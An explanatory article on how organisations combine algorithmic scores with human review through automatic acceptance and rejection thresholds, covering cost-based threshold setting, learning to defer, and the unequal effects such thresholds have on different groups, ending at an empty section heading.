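# Human review of automated scores: automatic acceptance and rejection thresholds and their effects on fairness

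## How scores, thresholds and human review are combined

Employers, payment companies, insurers and public agencies make the same kind of decision about very large numbers of people, such as whether to interview an applicant, let a card payment through or pay a claim. Many of them use an algorithm for part of this work. It gives each case a score, which usually estimates the likelihood of an outcome such as fraud or good job performance. The organisation then chooses one or more thresholds, the scores at which the treatment of a case changes.

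The designs discussed here usually have two thresholds. Without human review, cases at one end of the scale get the favourable outcome (automatic acceptance) and cases at the other end get the unfavourable outcome (automatic rejection). A human reviewer decides the cases in between, the review band. Passing a case from the algorithm to a person is called deferral. Researchers also use the term abstention when the algorithm only declines to decide.

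### A job application and a card payment

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a typical job application in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and may then score, rank or filter it. An applicant with a high score may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while one who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter sees the application.

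Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance that an applicant would do the job well, and the employer sets its thresholds at 0.3 and 0.8. An applicant who scores 0.85 gets an interview invitation that no recruiter approved. An application that scores 0.55 joins a queue for a recruiter to read. An applicant who scores 0.25 gets a rejection email, and no recruiter reads the CV. The same happens to an applicant who scores 0.29, but a recruiter reads the application of someone who scores 0.31, even though the two scores are almost the same.

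Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, uses a similar system, named Radar, to screen card payments for fraud. Radar scores each payment from 0 to 99 during checkout. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* lists the default thresholds, which are 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk. In the documentation's examples, Radar allows a payment that scores 23, allows one that scores 68 but places it in the business's manual review queue (a feature of some plans only), and blocks one that scores 92. A business that knows a blocked customer to be honest can add the card or email address to an allow list. This protects the customer's later payments but does not retry the one that failed.

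A score above the upper threshold therefore triggers automatic acceptance in hiring but automatic rejection in fraud screening. This difference also swaps the meanings of some standard error terms, as explained below.

The two systems also differ in what happens when nobody reviews a case. The payment scored 68 goes through before a reviewer sees it, so the customer keeps the favourable outcome if no review takes place. The applicant scored 0.55 gets nothing until a recruiter acts. If the recruiter fills all the interview slots from the top of the list, an applicant in the review band is in effect rejected, but after a delay.

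### The main variants

Organisations do not always automate both ends of the scale, and some automate neither.

| Design | Scores in the person's favour | Middle scores | Scores against the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided automation | Automatic acceptance | Human decides | Automatic rejection |
| Automatic rejection only | Human decides | Human decides | Automatic rejection |
| Automatic acceptance only | Automatic acceptance | Human decides | Human decides |
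| Mandatory action with override | Human decides | Human decides | Staff must act, unless a supervisor overrides |
| Score as advice | Human decides, with the score in view | Human decides, with the score in view | Human decides, with the score in view |

Hiring often uses automatic rejection only, where software removes the low scorers and recruiters choose among the rest. The games-based assessments analysed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) come close to this, since hiring managers are unlikely to consider applicants who score below 0.5 any further.

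Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) automates some eligibility approvals but no refusals. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool for visitor records, the documents that let visitors extend their stay. The tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to an officer. An officer also runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. The tool applies if-then rules rather than a cut-off on a numerical score, but it works like an automatic acceptance threshold. It never refuses an application or recommends a refusal, and IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* says the same of all the department's AI tools. If the tool fails to identify an application as routine, the applicant waits longer but still gets a decision from an officer.

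A mandatory threshold leaves the decision formally with staff but makes it harder for them to depart from the score than to follow it. Child welfare agencies have used such thresholds for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. If the risk score is above a certain level, staff must open an investigation unless a supervisor steps in. A human decision that departs from what the score or the rule indicates is called an override, and here it requires a second person.

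When a score is only advice, there is officially no threshold, but the screen design tends to reintroduce one. Some employers see applicants' scores as red, amber and green labels, and the boundaries between the colours act as thresholds. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example in which a manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager formally made every decision, the ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated because the manager merely "rubber-stamped" them.

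### Why organisations do this, and who picks the numbers

Volume is the main reason people don't review every case. In IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*, Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, reports between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role. At five minutes each, 2,000 applications would take one recruiter about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Bortz adds that a strong candidate who waits two weeks for an answer may already have taken another job. Payment decisions allow even less time because the customer is waiting at the checkout.

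Speed and the cost of reviewers matter to public agencies too. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department can assess the eligibility of non-complex files 87% faster with its system, which frees officers for harder cases. ICO's *Recruitment rewired* acknowledges that automated tools can help employers handle high volumes of applications consistently as well as quickly. A threshold of 0.3 stays the same from one application to the next, while a recruiter's standards can vary with fatigue. But if the score is wrong about some type of applicant, the system repeats that error whenever someone of that type applies.

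Several parties often share in setting the thresholds. A vendor supplies a default and its client may change it. In the hiring data of Bommasani and colleagues, the vendor recommended a cut at 0.5, while some clients preferred three or five tiers. Stripe is moving away from a single fixed threshold. With Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, a business picks a goal (maximum protection, maximum revenue or a balance of the two) and the software manages the block threshold. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* still lets a business customise a threshold. Under the automatic setting, the software may block a payment at a threshold that no person chose.

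At IRCC, officers write some of the rules, and machine learning derives others from past files. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts then review the rules, and IRCC controls every update. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so applicants cannot find out how close their case came to routine approval.

Staffing can also determine the thresholds. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start with a review budget, which is the number of cases that humans can handle, and search for the pair of thresholds that performs best within it. Where costs are known, an organisation can instead derive the thresholds from the cost of each error and each review. Under a review budget, the width of the review band depends on how many reviewers the organisation employs. An applicant who scores 0.29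 might therefore be reviewed by a person in a quiet month but rejected automatically in a busy one.

### Errors, calibration and coverage

A system of this kind can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly treats as having the outcome the score predicts, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly treats as lacking that outcome. In hiring, the predicted outcome is good performance, so a capable applicant whom the employer turns away is a false negative. In fraud screening, the predicted outcome is fraud, so an honest customer whose card is blocked is a false positive. The terms "wrong rejection" and "wrong acceptance" are clearer because they mean the same thing in both settings.

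The expected number of errors depends on calibration. A score is calibrated if about 70% of the cases scored at 70% turn out positive, and likewise for other scores. A score can be calibrated overall but not within each group. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups score 70%, and 80 from the first group and 60 from the second would do the job well. The total is 140 out of 200, or 70%, but the score is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

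If the scores are calibrated, they can be used to calculate the expected number of errors. On a scale where high scores lead to acceptance, as in hiring, Muric and Minton's formulas add *p* to the expected number of false negatives for each automatically rejected case with score *p*, and 1 − *p* to the expected number of false positives for each automatically accepted case. Cases in the review band add no errors because Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer.

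Take 1,000 job applications and the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 again:

| Score | Applications | What happens | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | Automatic rejection | 60 wrong rejections |
| 0.5 | 250 | Human review | None, if reviewers are perfect |
| 0.9 | 150 | Automatic acceptance | 15 wrong acceptances |

The algorithm decides 750 of the 1,000 cases, so coverage, the share of cases decided automatically, is 75%. It rejects 600 people with low scores, 60 of whom would have done well. Wrong rejections are to be expected among so many people even when the score is perfectly calibrated, and the employer cannot tell which 60 they are without looking further.

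Perfect reviewers would advance half of the 250 applicants in the band and reject the other half. The employer would then reject 725 people, 600 of them (83%) without a human reading their applications. It would advance 275 people, and a human would have read the applications of 125 of them (45%). The employer could truthfully say that its process includes human review and that recruiters read hundreds of applications, even though no human read the applications of most of the people it rejected. Reporting 75% coverage would not reveal this, because the automated decisions could be mostly acceptances or mostly rejections.

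*Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on European data protection law, notes that some people in a process may be selectively subject to automation even when its human input is generally adequate. Understanding what "human review" means in a given system therefore requires knowing what share of the rejected people received it.

The assumption of a perfect reviewer also ignores that reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A recruiter who sees a score of 0.35 beside a CV full of relevant experience may still reject the applicant, trusting that the score reflects a real weakness. Automation bias can affect any decision a person makes with the score in view, whether in the review band, under a mandatory threshold or with the score as advice only, but not automatic rejections, which involve no reviewer.

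### Comparing groups

Counting errors requires knowing how each person would have turned out, which an employer rarely learns about people it rejected. Comparisons between groups often use the selection rate, which is easier to observe. This is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome, either at one stage or overall. *The Rules of the City of New York*, which govern audits of automated hiring tools, give the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply and 40 who get an interview, a selection rate of 40%.

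The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) gives an example in which 30% of one group's candidates and 20% of another's reach the shortlist. The second group's impact ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold for possible discrimination under the US four-fifths rule.

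This rule of thumb comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which are in the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026. The underlying legal idea is disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. Liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

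An impact ratio can change depending on the score at which it is measured. For tools that produce a score, New York City also allows a ratio based on the share of each group scoring above the sample's median. An employer whose threshold is far from the median could report a good ratio at the median and have a much worse one at the threshold it uses to decide cases.

The impact ratio is also of little use where rejections are rare, as they are in most payment screening. If a system approves 99% of one group's payments and 97% of another's, the impact ratio is 0.98, far above four-fifths, even though the second group's payments are three times as likely to be blocked.

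## Where the thresholds should go: the cost calculation

The method for deriving thresholds from the costs of mistakes and reviews comes from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters on business documents such as cheques. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published it in 1957 and extended it in a 1970 paper. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

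### Chow's rule

Chow's machine could either identify a character or make no decision and leave the document to be rescanned or inspected manually. Chow called this second option "reject", and researchers still use the term "reject option" to mean deferral, not automatic rejection.

The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, counting deferral as one of the actions. If all errors cost the same and correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold depends only on t, the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of an error. The machine decides only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − t. If an error costs ten times as much as a deferral, t is 0.1 and that probability must be at least 90%.

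With two possible answers, the rule produces two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes them as t and 1 − t, so if t is 0.2, a human reviews scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The paper also points out that the score need not be exact everywhere, as long as each case lands on the correct side of each threshold. Cases at 0.88 and 0.96, for example, are treated the same.

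If t is above one half, the review band disappears. The likelier of two answers is right at least half the time, so the expected cost of an automatic decision is at most half the cost of an error, and deferral costs more than that. Chow also proved that the overall error rate can't exceed t. The overall rate is an average, though, and a case that only just qualifies for an automatic decision has a chance of error close to t.

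### A fraud example with three costs

In most real decisions the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose an insurer has a calibrated score p, the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Paying a fraudulent claim costs the insurer 100, blocking an honest one costs 40, and a review costs 4. For now, assume that reviewers are always right. The expected cost of a claim is then:

- 100p if the insurer pays it automatically
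- 40(1 − p) if the insurer blocks it automatically
- 4 if a reviewer decides

Paying is better than reviewing when 100p is less than 4, so when p is below 0.04. Blocking is better than reviewing when 40(1 − p) is less than 4, so when p is above 0.90. Each threshold depends on the cost of only one of the two mistakes. If the insurer doubled its estimate of what fraud costs, the threshold for blocking people automatically would stay at 0.90.

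Without reviewers, the insurer would use a single cut-off at about 0.286, where paying and blocking cost the same on average. Review is worth most at that point, because either automatic decision would have an average cost of about 28.6.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 20% of frauds and block 10% of honest claims, a review still costs 4 in staff time, but missed frauds add 20p and wrongly blocked claims add 4(1 − p), for a total of 8 + 16p. Paying without review is then cheaper when p is below about 0.095, and blocking without review is cheaper when p is above about 0.571.

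| Probability of fraud | Pay | Block | Perfect review | Faulty review | Cheapest with perfect review | Cheapest with faulty review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 39.2 | 4 | 8.3 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.07 | 7 | 37.2 | 4 | 9.1 | Review | Pay |
| 0.30 | 30 | 28 | 4 | 12.8 | Review | Review |
| 0.75 | 75 | 10 | 4 | 20 | Review | Block |
| 0.95 | 95 | 2 | 4 | 23.2 | Block | Block |

Most of the change in the upper threshold comes from the frauds that reviewers miss. If missing one fraud in five were their only fault, the threshold would still fall from 0.90 to 0.60, because these misses are expensive where most claims are fraudulent.

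So if cost is the only consideration, less accurate reviewers justify more automation. If reviewers misjudged about 43% of honest claims and the same share of fraudulent ones, no claim would be worth reviewing.

Automatic blocking can save the insurer money even when reviewers would have approved nine out of ten of the honest claims it blocks. Take 1,000 claims that score 0.75, of which 250 are honest. Automatic blocking turns away all 250 honest claimants and costs the insurer 10,000. Reviewers who sometimes err would turn away only 25 of them but would also pay 150 fraudulent claims, for a total cost of 20,000. A claim just above the upper threshold of 0.571 is blocked without review, even though it has a 43% chance of being honest.

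Instead of automating more decisions, the insurer could respond to bad reviewers by spending more on each review. If an error-free review cost 10, it would be cheaper than the faulty review for every claim scoring above 0.125, and the review band would run from 0.10 to 0.75. The calculation treats review quality as fixed, so it omits this option unless someone adds it to the list of actions. It also assumes that reviewers err at the same rate at every score, which would be untrue if they had automation bias.

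### When the number of reviewers is fixed

An organisation that can't easily put a price on a review can work from a fixed review budget instead, as Muric and Minton do. The right place for the review band then depends on what the organisation wants to maximise.

If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the review band should sit around 0.5. An automatic decision follows the more likely answer, so it is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect review removes that risk, which is greatest at 0.5. The organisation should therefore review the cases nearest 0.5 first and work outwards until it runs out of reviewer time.

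Each additional review prevents fewer errors as the band widens. In the earlier example of 1,000 job applications, reviewing the 250 that scored 0.5 prevents 125 errors. Another 250 reviews would have to go to applications that scored 0.1 or 0.9, and would prevent only 25. Chow derived the same pattern in 1970, showing that the first deferrals remove the most errors and that each further reduction in error requires more deferrals.

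Accuracy weights wrong rejections and wrong acceptances equally. With the unequal costs of the fraud example, reviews are most valuable for claims scored around 0.286 instead. If the insurer has only enough perfect reviewers for claims between 0.20 and 0.50, a claim at 0.60 would be blocked automatically, even though a review costing 4 would prevent an expected loss of 16.

The band also moves if the organisation judges its system by F1. This measure combines precision (the share of cases classed as positive that really are) with recall (the share of real positives that the system finds), and ignores correctly identified negatives. For a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't be above 0.5. If the best achievable F1 is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.3. The band that makes best use of reviewers is then no longer centred on 0.5 and may be lopsided.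 In fraud screening, someone with a score of 0.45 is more likely honest than not but falls on the fraud side of the 0.3 cut-off, so choosing F1 can mean they are blocked unless a reviewer clears them.

The paper's main measure of benefit counts only true positives, so an organisation could maximise it by accepting everyone. A footnote suggests counting all correct decisions instead, which puts the band around 0.5.

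Muric and Minton tested the approach on 10,000 simulated cases with scores clustered near 0 and 1. With 20% of cases under review, the best F1 was about 0.93. On their company's own record-matching system, F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs under review. They had no true answers for those pairs, so they calculated this F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. Wrong scores near 0 and 1 would have produced an equally high F1.

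The framework assumes perfect calibration and perfect reviewers. Muric and Minton expect mild miscalibration to have little effect on the general pattern, and they leave imperfect reviewers to future work. As the fraud example shows, imperfect reviewers can change the upper threshold considerably.

Other work questions the first assumption. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and deferrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each predicted outcome. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states when it helps to automate only the most confident decisions. Accuracy among the automated cases rises steadily with the confidence threshold only if there is no "inversion zone", a range of confidence in which decisions are more accurate than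 those made with higher confidence.

Change over time can create such zones. Doku measured confidence in predictions about film ratings by the number of past ratings available, then tested it on later data. Accuracy fell at three points as the threshold rose, which was no better than deferring cases at random. Confidence measures that used recent behaviour, or disagreement between several models, reduced the number of drops to one or two. If an organisation responds to errors by requiring more extreme scores, the remaining automatic decisions may therefore be no more reliable.

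### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every deferral. But reviewers are better at some cases than others, and a case that is hard for the algorithm may be just as hard for them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that takes this into account. The training loss counts the model's error when it decides and the human's error when it defers. Madras and colleagues proved that this method reduces to the reject option when the human's expected loss is the same for every case.

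Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting this kind, the patients are better off with the model's answer. Sometimes the doctor is better even on cases where the model is fairly confident, and the model should then defer those cases.

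Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a system minimises errors by deferring exactly when the model's best answer is no more likely to be right than the human's answer on that case. If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, Chow's rule with t = 0.2 defers the case because it requires 80%. Learning to defer leaves the decision to the model if reviewers get only 65% of such cases right. If the model's answer has a 90% chance of being right and reviewers get 97% of such cases right, Chow's rule automates the decision, while learning to defer sends the case to reviewers.

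To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the correct answer and, when the human was right, also rewards deferral. A single model can thus learn both what to predict and when to defer. This can work better than training a predictor first and adding a deferral rule afterwards. For example, if a simple model can't learn two types of case at once and the human already handles one of them perfectly, the model should concentrate on the other, even though it may then be poor at cases it will never decide. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how the training methods developed and describes later versions that choose among several experts or predict quantities instead of categories.

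Learning to defer can mean that applicants no longer face a fixed cut-off. Madras and colleagues tried one version that still puts two thresholds on a score, and another in which deferral also depends on the other facts of the case. Under the second version, if two applicants both score 0.25, one may be rejected automatically while the other goes to a recruiter, because the system predicts that recruiters will judge the second application more accurately than the first. An applicant would find that harder to check than a published threshold.

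The method needs records of what human reviewers decided in similar cases and of the right answers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) explains why calibrated scores can't replace those records. A fixed rule that turns the calibrated forecasts of a human and an algorithm into a yes-or-no decision will be less accurate than either of them in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same one. It can safely switch to the other only when that forecaster is completely certain, and 95% is not enough.

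An ordinary two-threshold design can get fewer cases right than either the algorithm or the reviewers would alone. Suppose 500 cases fall in the automatic zones and 500 in the review band. The algorithm would get 450 of the automatic cases and 300 of the review cases right, and the reviewers would get 490 and 260, so each would get 750 right working alone. The combined system takes the algorithm's 450 and the reviewers' 260, for a total of 710. The algorithm is less accurate in the review band, as its uncertainty indicates, but the reviewers are even less accurate there, so sending them those cases doesn't help.

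A review budget can also be divided among the aspects of a single case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, asked which aspects a human should judge when an AI has already rated all of them. Their method favours aspects where human judgements vary in ways the AI's ratings miss, if that variation helps predict the outcome. An AI that is always too generous by the same amount causes little trouble, because its ratings are easy to correct.

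Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Predictions of reviewers' scores were almost as accurate with human judgements on three of ten aspects as with human judgements on all ten. This result is probably optimistic, since an AI extracted the "human" judgements from existing human-written reviews. In hiring, such a design could include a human judgement in the assessment of every application, but a recruiter who rates only the relevance of someone's experience has not reviewed the whole application.

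### Certifying decisions that nobody reviews

A calculated threshold is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Another approach is to test a threshold on a sample of cases before using it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, do this for systems in which one AI writes answers and a second AI scores them. An answer goes out without human review if its score passes the threshold.

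The organisation first picks the highest error rate it will tolerate among unreviewed answers, say 5%. Experts then check a sample of the answers that would go unreviewed at each candidate threshold. For each threshold, the organisation uses a statistical test to calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5% or more. A threshold passes only if this is very unlikely, and the test is stricter when there are many candidates, since one of them might pass by luck. The organisation uses the passing threshold that automates the most answers. If none passes, humans handle every answer.

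For a single threshold with a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, the test requires 59 checked answers with no errors. Halving the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of checks needed, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this. Running the AI more often does not help, because nobody can tell from its scores whether experts would accept its answers.

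In a test on questions about financial reports with an error tolerance of 5%, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts checked more answers. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.30% of the questions.

This is a stronger basis for leaving cases unreviewed than assuming the scores are calibrated, but the guarantee covers only the average error rate, and only while new cases resemble the sample. In decisions about people, a low average could hide a high error rate among rejections. Suppose a system makes 1,000 unreviewed decisions: 900 acceptances, 9 of them wrong, and 100 rejections, 30 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9%, within a 5% limit, but 30% of the rejections are wrong. To protect the people it rejects, an organisation would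 have to certify the rejections separately.

### Whose costs count

Chow treats costs as losses "incurred by the system", and his method takes them as given. That suits a machine that reads cheques. But when a system scores people, part of the cost falls on someone outside the organisation, and the calculation doesn't require the organisation to include it.

In the fraud example, the cost of 40 for blocking an honest claim might cover complaints and the insurer's lost business. The claimant may also have to borrow money or go without a repair. If that loss is worth 160, the full cost of a wrong block is 200. With the same faulty reviewers, a review now costs 24 at every score, and the review band moves from between 0.095 and 0.571 to between 0.24 and 0.88. Claims at 0.75, which the insurer was blocking automatically, go back to a reviewer. The insurer immediately pays claims between 0.095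 and 0.24, which used to wait for a review.

The gap between the two sets of costs may be wider in hiring. An employer with hundreds of capable applicants loses little by turning one away, because another can fill the post. With perfect reviewers, the threshold for automatic rejection is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. If a review costs 4 and the employer puts its own loss from a wrong rejection at 100, it automatically rejects only applicants who score below 0.04. If it puts the loss at 10, it rejects everyone below 0.4, including people with a 39% chance of doing the job well, even though a wrongly rejected applicant loses the same amount in both cases.

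## Why the same thresholds treat groups differently

The cost calculation gives one pair of thresholds for everyone, but two groups can still get automatic acceptance, human review and automatic rejection at very different rates. This can happen because their average scores differ, the algorithm measures one group less accurately, or the same score means something different in each group.

### A gap in average scores

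Suppose an employer scores applicants from two groups on a standardised scale. Group A's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores have the same spread but a mean of −0.5. The employer automatically accepts applicants who score above 1.5, automatically rejects those below −1, and sends the rest to a recruiter.

| Result | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
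|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Human review | 77.5% | 66.9% | 0.86 |
| Automatic rejection | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.94 |

The groups' averages are only half a standard deviation apart, but group A is automatically accepted about three times as often as group B. This happens because the bell curve thins out faster the farther a score lies from the average. If the groups are the same size, the ratio of group A to group B applicants is about 0.7 at a score of −1. This ratio grows by a factor of 1.65 with each additional point and reaches 2.4 at a score of 1.5.

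More cautious thresholds therefore make automatic decisions rarer but less equal between groups. If the employer raised the acceptance threshold to 2.5, the impact ratio for automatic acceptance would fall from 0.34 to 0.22. If it lowered the rejection threshold to −2, it would automatically reject far fewer people, but group B's rejection rate would be about three times group A's instead of twice.

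A rejection threshold can pass the four-fifths rule even when the overall selection process fails it. Suppose the threshold lets through 84.1% of group A and 69.1% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.82, and recruiters then pass 30% of the applicants they review from each group. With automatic acceptances included, the employer advances 29.9% of group A and 22.3% of group B, so the overall ratio is 0.75. The ratio falls because a smaller share of group B scored high enough to skip review. To raise it to 0.8, recruiters would have to pass about 32.4% of the group B applicants they review while still passing 30% of those from group A.

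Among rejected applicants, 40% of those from group B were also rejected automatically, without a recruiter seeing them, compared with 23% of those from group A.

These figures are the same whether group B's lower average reflects a real difference in ability or a bias in the score. If the groups are equally able and the score is biased, applicants from group B have to be better to reach the same threshold. The difference in ability is smaller than the half-point bias, because luck accounts for part of any high score. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the difference as the bias multiplied by the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. With a reliability of 0.8, a group B applicant at the threshold is on average 0.4 points more able than a group A applicant with the same score.

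An employer could look for such a bias by comparing how accepted applicants from each group perform, which economists call the outcome test. But this comparison can mislead. Even with an unbiased score, if group B really is half a point less able on average, Arbuzov's formula predicts that its applicants at the threshold will perform 0.1 points worse than group A's. The employer also can't run the test on automatic rejections, because it never learns how those people would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

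### A less reliable score

A score can be right on average about two equally able groups but more accurate about one. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) suggest two reasons. The other group's results may vary more on a given test, or evaluators may have less experience with that group. An algorithm may likewise have less data about it.

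The best estimate of someone's ability then depends on their group as well as their test score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the formula:

best estimate = reliability × test score + (1 − reliability) × group average

The less reliable the test, the closer each estimate of ability is to the average. If the average is 0, an applicant with a test score of 2 has an estimated ability of 1.6 when the reliability is 0.8, but only 1.0 when it is 0.5. For a test score of −2, the estimates are −1.6 and −1.0.

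Suppose both groups have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the employer sets its thresholds at 1.2 and −1.2. The effect of noise depends on whether the employer applies those thresholds to best estimates or to raw test scores:

| Scores used | Result | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | Automatic acceptance | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Best estimates | Automatic rejection | 9.0% | 4.5% |
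| Best estimates | Human review | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Raw test scores | Automatic acceptance | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| Raw test scores | Automatic rejection | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| Raw test scores | Human review | 71.7% | 60.4% |

Applying the thresholds to best estimates gives the noisier group half as many automatic acceptances and rejections as the other group. Applying them to raw scores gives it more of both, because noise spreads raw scores out. Emelianov and colleagues proved more generally that when an employer selects fewer than half of its applicants, the noisier group gets more than its share of places if the employer ranks by raw scores and less than its share if it ranks by best estimates.

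A score that is calibrated within each group behaves like a best estimate. If the score is the probability that an applicant is above average, and the algorithm automatically rejects applicants below 10% and accepts those above 90%, it accepts 26% of the well-measured group and 10% of the noisier one. The rejection rates are also 26% and 10%.

The same thresholds hurt the strongest members of the noisier group most. With best estimates and thresholds of ±1.2, an applicant whose true ability is 2 has an 84% chance of automatic acceptance in the well-measured group and a 34% chance in the noisier one. Automatic rejections are rarer in the noisier group but less trustworthy. An applicant from that group with an estimate of exactly −1.2 has a 4.5% chance of being above average, compared with 0.4% for an applicant from the well-measured group with the same estimate.

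Whether more review helps the group with noisier scores depends on what share of applicants the reviewers pass. If they pass half of the applicants they see, that group's lost automatic acceptances and avoided automatic rejections cancel out. If they pass 30%, the employer advances 33.6% of the well-measured group and 31.8% of the noisier one.

Noise can also distort the outcome test. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, considered a fixed threshold on raw scores, with ability and noise both normally distributed and unrelated. If more than about 80% of people would pass without noise, adding some can raise the average ability of those who pass, because many of the people it removes would only just have qualified. An employer with a lenient rejection threshold could therefore see better average performance from the group it measures less accurately, while making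 more mistakes about that group.

### From wages to cut-offs

Economists have studied unreliable tests since 1972, when Edmund Phelps published a model of how employers judge workers. Fang and Moro's survey, *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010), describes two ways the model can produce unequal treatment. Employers may mark down individuals because their group has a lower average, or they may have a less informative test for one of two equally able groups.

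Phelps mostly assumed that tests were more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, and pointed out that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They also argued that unreliability alone does not lower a group's average pay. If employers pay workers according to their estimated ability, the best workers in the group with less reliable tests earn less than equally able workers in the other group, but the weakest earn more, and the differences cancel out.

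A cut-off can upset this balance because someone whose estimate falls just short gets no job at all. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which many applicants compete for a few places. The well-measured group has more estimates at the very top, so its members take most of the places. As the number of applicants per place grows, the chance that they take every place approaches 100%.

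Groups that start out with the same ability can also come to differ in it. In a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz, workers whose skills employers measure less accurately gain less by improving them, so they invest less in training and end up with lower average pay than workers whose skills are measured more accurately.

*Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) extended this work to employers that use several tests. In its model, applicants are either skilled or unskilled, and each pass-or-fail test can give the wrong result. Both groups contain the same share of skilled people, but the tests misjudge one group more often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if both groups take the same number of tests and face the same pass mark, the employer will reject a larger share of the skilled applicants in the more often misjudged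 group and hire a larger share of its unskilled ones.

Suppose applicants must pass at least two of three tests to be hired. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, 2.8% of skilled applicants are rejected and 2.8% of unskilled applicants are hired. If each test is wrong 30% of the time, both figures rise to 21.6%. Cohen and colleagues warn that when the tests are less accurate for one group, the employer will fire more of the people it hired from that group, and may wrongly conclude that the group is less skilled.

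One remedy is to gather more information about the group with noisier scores. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, that group's noise variance is four times as large. The employer could equalise accuracy by giving each applicant in that group four tests and averaging the scores, while giving other applicants one test.

Cohen and colleagues also analysed an employer that keeps testing an applicant until their estimated chance of being skilled crosses a rejection or acceptance threshold. In this two-threshold design, "review" means another test. An employer that considers only its own costs will reject anyone whose estimated chance falls below a new applicant's. Failing the first test is then enough for rejection, and skilled applicants from the group with noisier test results fail it more often.

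Setting a lower rejection threshold for the group with noisier tests can equalise the rates at which skilled applicants from each group are turned away. If 30% of applicants are skilled, and the tests are wrong 10% of the time for one group and 30% for the other, Cohen and colleagues' formula lowers the second group's threshold from 30% to 10%, and the employer has to run more tests.

### When the same score means different things

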